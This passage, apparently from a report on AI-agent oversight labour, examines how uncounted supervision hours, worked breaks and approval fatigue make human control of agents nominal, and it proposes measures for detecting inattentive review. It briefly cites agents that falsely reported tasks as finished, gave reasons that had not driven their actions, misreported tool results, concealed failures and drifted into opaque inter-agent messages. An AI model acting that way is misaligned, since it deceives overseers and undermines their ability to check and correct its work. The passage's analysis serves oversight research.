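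Better figures come from Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 people in the United States who rate and label data for AI companies. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid for time without tasks. The median paid week was 29 hours. Someone who worked those hours and waited another eight unpaid would spend 37 hours at the computer, and the payroll would omit 22 per cent of them. The union has an interest in the result, and dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to respond.

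Another mistake is to count only clicks and keystrokes. Suppose Ana answers 24 requests an hour, spending two minutes and clicking once on each. A program that counts a minute as active only if she clicks or types during it would record at most 24 of the 48 minutes she spends answering. A colleague who approved the same requests without reading them would look just as busy. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 software developers, the supervision activities that stood out as mentally demanding involved understanding and checking work the developer had not produced. Much of that is reading, which requires few clicks or keystrokes.

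Employers also record breaks that employees worked through. Looman warned that some timekeeping systems predict an employee's entries from past ones and deduct a meal break even on a day when she worked through it. The Berkeley study of a 200-person technology company suggests that AI use could easily lead to the same error. The researchers observed staff on site two days a week and held more than 40 interviews. Their article, *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, describes employees who sent prompts during lunch, while a file loaded, or as a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desks. This rarely felt like extra work, so few would have thought to record it.

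The same hour can also be counted twice, once as supervision and once as another task. Ye, one of the Berkeley researchers, told Laura Counts of the university's business school that people ran AI processes in the background while they attended meetings or drafted documents. If Ana spends an hour in a budget meeting with her agents open on a laptop, her calendar shows an hour of meeting and the staffing plan shows an hour of active watching, even though she may have watched the agents for no more than a few minutes.

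An employer can record supervision hours accurately and still count someone as overseeing agents whose work she could not have followed. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimated how long the company's employees would need just to read what their agents produce. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the results for a week's output: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, but an engineer would have to read 2,650 words a minute to finish in a 40-hour week.

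Good oversight doesn't require reading every line, since tests and summaries can cover much of the work. But a record that an engineer reviewed everything would be false if some lines went unread.

These mistakes can easily occur together. Ana's employer could understate how much she works by leaving out her standby and interrupted lunches, and also overstate how well she controls the agents by counting her meetings as supervision and assuming that she follows every agent. The payroll department and the safety auditor would then each have a wrong record of the same day, and neither would have a reason to compare it with the other's.

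### Ana's hidden hours

If the employer records only Ana's eight-hour shift, her evening requests, night call-outs and morning review go uncounted. These take up 1.75 of her 9.75 hours of activity, or 18 per cent. If the payroll program also deducts a half-hour lunch that she ate at her screen, the uncounted share rises to 23 per cent.

The missing hours also make Ana look faster. If her agents complete 975 payments a day, that is 100 for each hour she is active, but about 122 for each hour recorded, or 22 per cent more. A manager who had planned for 100 might conclude that she could supervise 14 agents instead of 12, and even think this cautious, because a 22 per cent increase would give her between 14 and 15.

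In the simple queueing model, adding two agents raises the average wait from eight minutes to 28 if the agents keep working while they wait. But the manager may never see the longer wait, because Ana could keep it at about eight minutes by cutting her average decision from 120 seconds to 105. She might save those 15 seconds by no longer comparing a supplier's bank details with the last invoice.

The extra agents also create work outside her shift. If the evening requests, call-outs and logs grow in proportion, her hidden activity rises from an hour and three-quarters to just over two hours. The records would then overstate her productivity by 26 per cent, so the next staffing decision would be based on a larger error than the last.

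However, a manager who knows that Ana answers her phone at three in the morning may decide against adding agents, regardless of the hours on her timesheet. The calculation shows only how large the mistake could be if he relied on the records.

### From missing hours to routine approvals

Ana's case is one version of a longer causal chain. When supervision time goes unrecorded, supervision appears to take no time, so managers assign more agents. Overseers then have less attention for each decision and begin to approve requests by habit, though the records still show a human in charge. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

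| Step | Evidence | What researchers still need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision time goes unrecorded | Direct | How many hours official timesheets miss |
| Unrecorded time looks free | By analogy | Whether managers of overseers plan from those timesheets |
| Managers therefore assign more agents | Missing | Whether correcting the records changes the number of agents |
| Each decision gets less attention | By analogy | How review time changes as agents are added |
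| Approvals become routine | Direct, but weak | How many harmful requests overseers approve |
| Records still show a human in charge | By analogy | How often an agent's approval log hides inattention |

#### Unrecorded time

Several surveys suggest that people spend more time on AI than their employers realise. According to Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable*, workers spend an average of 6.4 hours a week giving AI context, checking its output and fixing its mistakes, which some now call "botsitting". Supervising the output takes 2.2 of those hours. UC Today's *Report Finds AI Is Saving Workers 12 Hours a Week* puts the British total at a similar 6.3 hours and says that most organisations are unaware of it.

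Workers may overlook some of this time themselves. Newport's *AI Isn't Breaking Work. It's Already Broken* reports on a survey in which 6,000 digital workers said AI saved them an average of 11 hours a week. Rebecca Hinds, who heads the institute behind the survey, thinks they left out much of the time they spent waiting for agents. Her institute belongs to Glean, which sells AI software to companies, so these figures do not independently confirm each other. They also rely on people's recollections, which were not compared with timesheets.

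The Berkeley study is more convincing because a researcher watched people at work. Engineers reviewed and corrected colleagues' AI-assisted code in chat threads and quick conversations at someone's desk. A formal record of code reviews would miss this oversight.

TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* says some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described working more than 90 hours a week during development pushes that lasted for weeks. It is unclear how much of that time they spent supervising AI. If these employees are exempt from overtime, US wage law doesn't require their employers to record their daily hours.

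#### Time that looks free

The best evidence that employers use more of their workers' time when it costs them nothing comes from other industries. American railways could leave crews waiting in limbo time when it had no limit, and South Korean employers lengthened apartment guards' unpaid breaks without sending them home earlier. However, those employers knew about the hours, and a manager who doesn't know about Ana's standby time may behave differently from one who has found a way not to pay for it.

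Overseers may add to the impression that supervision takes no effort. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 83 per cent of the developers said agents reduced their workload. Yet half of all respondents said this and also rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Both answers can be true, since writing code by hand may have taken even more effort. But a manager who hears only that the workload has fallen is likely to think the developers can supervise more agents.

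Measuring how long agents wait can mislead managers too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents at Anthropic spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, which makes people look like the bottleneck. Neely (2026) points out in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* that such a measure counts the hours after someone has gone home for the night as a delay. If an agent asks a question at 17:00 and its overseer answers as soon as her shift begins at 09:00, the agent has still waited 16 hours. A manager who wanted to improve the figure could put her on standby, at the expense of her sleep, or stop requiring her approval and lose a check on the agent.

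#### More agents for each overseer

None of this shows that managers assign more agents because they have miscounted hours. The closest evidence comes from the Berkeley researchers, who found that workers took on tasks that might once have justified hiring someone. Ye told Counts that this extra effort could gradually become the expected standard. But these workers mostly expanded their own jobs, the company didn't require anyone to use AI, and the researchers did not trace staffing decisions to timesheets.

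Employers also cut oversight for reasons unrelated to how they record supervision time. Uber, for example, would probably have taken the second person out of its test cars even with accurate timesheets. Finding that a company has too many agents per overseer is therefore not enough to show that miscounted hours were the cause.

#### Less attention and routine approval

An overseer with more agents has less time for each, unless something reduces the work per agent, as better software can. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports interviews with 14 developers and presents a tool for planning, tracking and prioritising several coding sessions at once. In a controlled study with 16 participants, people who used the tool completed more tasks, ran more agents and spent less effort keeping track of them, but some felt less familiar with the code. The tool may have helped them manage the agents while making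 it harder to judge the results, but the study was too small to settle that.

Data workers report a more direct kind of time pressure. In the union's survey, more than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Their employers set the pace, while a queue of agents would set Ana's, but in both cases someone who takes longer over a difficult item falls behind.

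Agents can make the pressure worse by presenting every request as urgent. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compared them to children who show as much alarm over an unopened juice box as over a bleeding finger. An overseer who can't tell from the alert which requests are serious has to check them all. After enough trivial ones, she may approve the next request without reviewing it properly.

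Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' own accounts of this kind of approval fatigue. These accounts are direct evidence that people feel it, but not of how many harmful actions they let through. The danger is still clear, because an overseer who trusted an agent's summary would approve work that was wrongly reported as finished. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 41 per cent of developers said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

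#### A human on the record

An approval log usually contains a name, a time and the word "approved", whether the overseer read for two minutes or two seconds. Neely similarly argues that attention can fade without a compliance report showing it. The clearest case involves a car rather than an AI agent. Uber officially had an operator supervising its test car in Tempe, but the operator was distracted.

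The person recorded as the reviewer may also have handed the checking to software. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who set up models from different companies to audit each other's work, so that some checks ran without the developers. This made sense because different models miss different errors, and many of the developers still reviewed the work after the agents had. But if Ana set up such a system and her employer recorded its checks as hers, the count of human reviews would be too high.

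An incident described by Fortune (2026) shows how little a nominal overseer can do when away from the controls. A user named Yue had tested an agent for weeks on a trial inbox. When she let it work on her real one, it lost her original instruction, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. She called this a "rookie mistake". A way to stop the agent from her phone might have helped, but accurate records of her hours would not have. Neither her case nor the crash in Tempe shows that miscounted hours caused a failure.

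### Agents too fast or opaque to follow

Human control could weaken even if every employer counted supervision time perfectly, because AI can produce work faster than people can read it. If reading a week's output takes 424 hours for each Anthropic engineer, each engineer would need almost 11 full-time readers. Correcting timesheets would not close that gap. In finance and accounting, the 43 hours come to slightly more than one full-time reader per employee. That would be expensive, but an employer could conceivably pay for it or reduce the output by a third.

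Even an overseer with enough time may be reading misleading records. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that had not driven their actions, misreported what their tools had returned, or wrote reports that concealed failures. Reid and colleagues warn that when several agents work together, their messages to each other may drift into forms people can't understand. A well-rested overseer would also misunderstand such records, but she might suspect sooner that something was wrong.

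The loss of skill that Bainbridge described could also weaken control, regardless of how employers count hours. Engineers at Anthropic reported a shift towards managing AI systems, and some said that colleagues now asked Claude questions they would once have asked a person.

An employer could test these explanations by planting errors and recording when overseers miss them. If fatigue from uncounted hours is the main cause, overseers should miss more errors late in a shift or after a disturbed night, and fewer once a colleague takes over their standby. If the main cause is that the agents are too fast or too opaque, rested overseers in their first hour should miss almost as many errors as tired ones. To test the missing step, whether miscounted hours lead managers to assign more agents, a company could correct the timesheets at a random half of its sites and see whether managers there assign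 fewer.

No one has run such tests yet, but the answer probably depends on the work. Coding agents already produce far more than one person can read, so speed and opacity are likely to matter most in coding. Ana's requests are short and concern invoices she understands, so her control is more likely to depend on whether she has slept and how many requests are waiting, which are the problems that miscounting hides.

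### What accurate records would repair

With accurate records, Ana's manager could see that she is active for 9.75 hours a day, that her productivity is ordinary and that two call-outs interrupted her night. He could then give her a later start, move the morning review to a colleague or keep her at 12 agents. The records would also help her claim unpaid wages and let an investigator work out how long she had been awake before a bad approval.

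They would not make an agent's log accurate, restore lost skills or give Ana the authority to refuse a payment. They could even reduce oversight, since an employer that sees the full cost might remove the overseer instead of easing her workload.

Employers already hold some of the data they need to count supervision time. Anthropic used its session logs to estimate that the share of interactive sessions spent managing agents had risen from 10 to 22 per cent. These logs don't record time spent reading a printout or lying awake waiting for an alarm, so employers would also have to use standby rotas and ask people about their breaks.

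It would also have to protect the records from later changes. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) describes payroll and timekeeping software as the official record of what employers owe, and warns that automatic deductions and edits can quietly change that record. The memo recommends an audit trail that shows which data and rules the software used, what changed and who approved the change. If Ana's system kept one, an auditor could see that the system deducted her lunch break at 13:00 and that she approved a payment at 13:10.

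### How to detect nominal oversight

An employer can record supervision hours correctly and still not know whether the overseer was really checking. It can look for signs of inattention, but each also has a harmless explanation.

| Measure | Warning sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Review time per decision | Reviews are too short for the amount of material | The overseer has seen the same request many times |
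| Rejection rate | It falls as the shift goes on | The later requests are safer |
| Planted errors caught | She catches fewer after a disturbed night | That day's errors were harder to spot |
| Hours since last rest | She has gone days without a full night off | Calls were brief and she slept well between them |

Review time is most useful when the employer compares it with the length of the request. At 250 words a minute, a 400-word explanation takes 96 seconds to read. An overseer who approves it after ten seconds has had time to read about 40 words. She may recognise the request and know which 40 words matter, but if she approves unfamiliar requests just as quickly, she is not reviewing them. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

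One shift may provide too little data to interpret a change in a reviewer's rejection rate. Ana answers 192 requests in a shift. If she normally rejects eight and one day rejects four, chance could easily explain the difference. If her rejections fall from 160 one month to 80 the next, something has changed, but the rate alone can't show whether she has stopped looking or the agents have improved. Planted errors help to separate the two because the employer knows she should have rejected them.

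Overseers can learn to satisfy any of these measures. Mitchell and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people treat it as a target. If Ana's manager required at least 90 seconds per review, she could open a request, look at something else and approve it when the time was up. If he rewarded rejections, she might refuse harmless payments. It would be safer to use the data to adjust shifts and the number of agents, but not in individual performance reviews.

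The number of hours since Ana's last proper rest is harder to fake, because it depends on the call-outs and the rota. Suppose her employer defines proper rest as at least six hours in a row without a request or call-out, and her phone wakes her at 03:00 and 05:00 every night. By 17:00 on Friday, she has gone 104 hours without proper rest, but her timesheet shows five eight-hour days.
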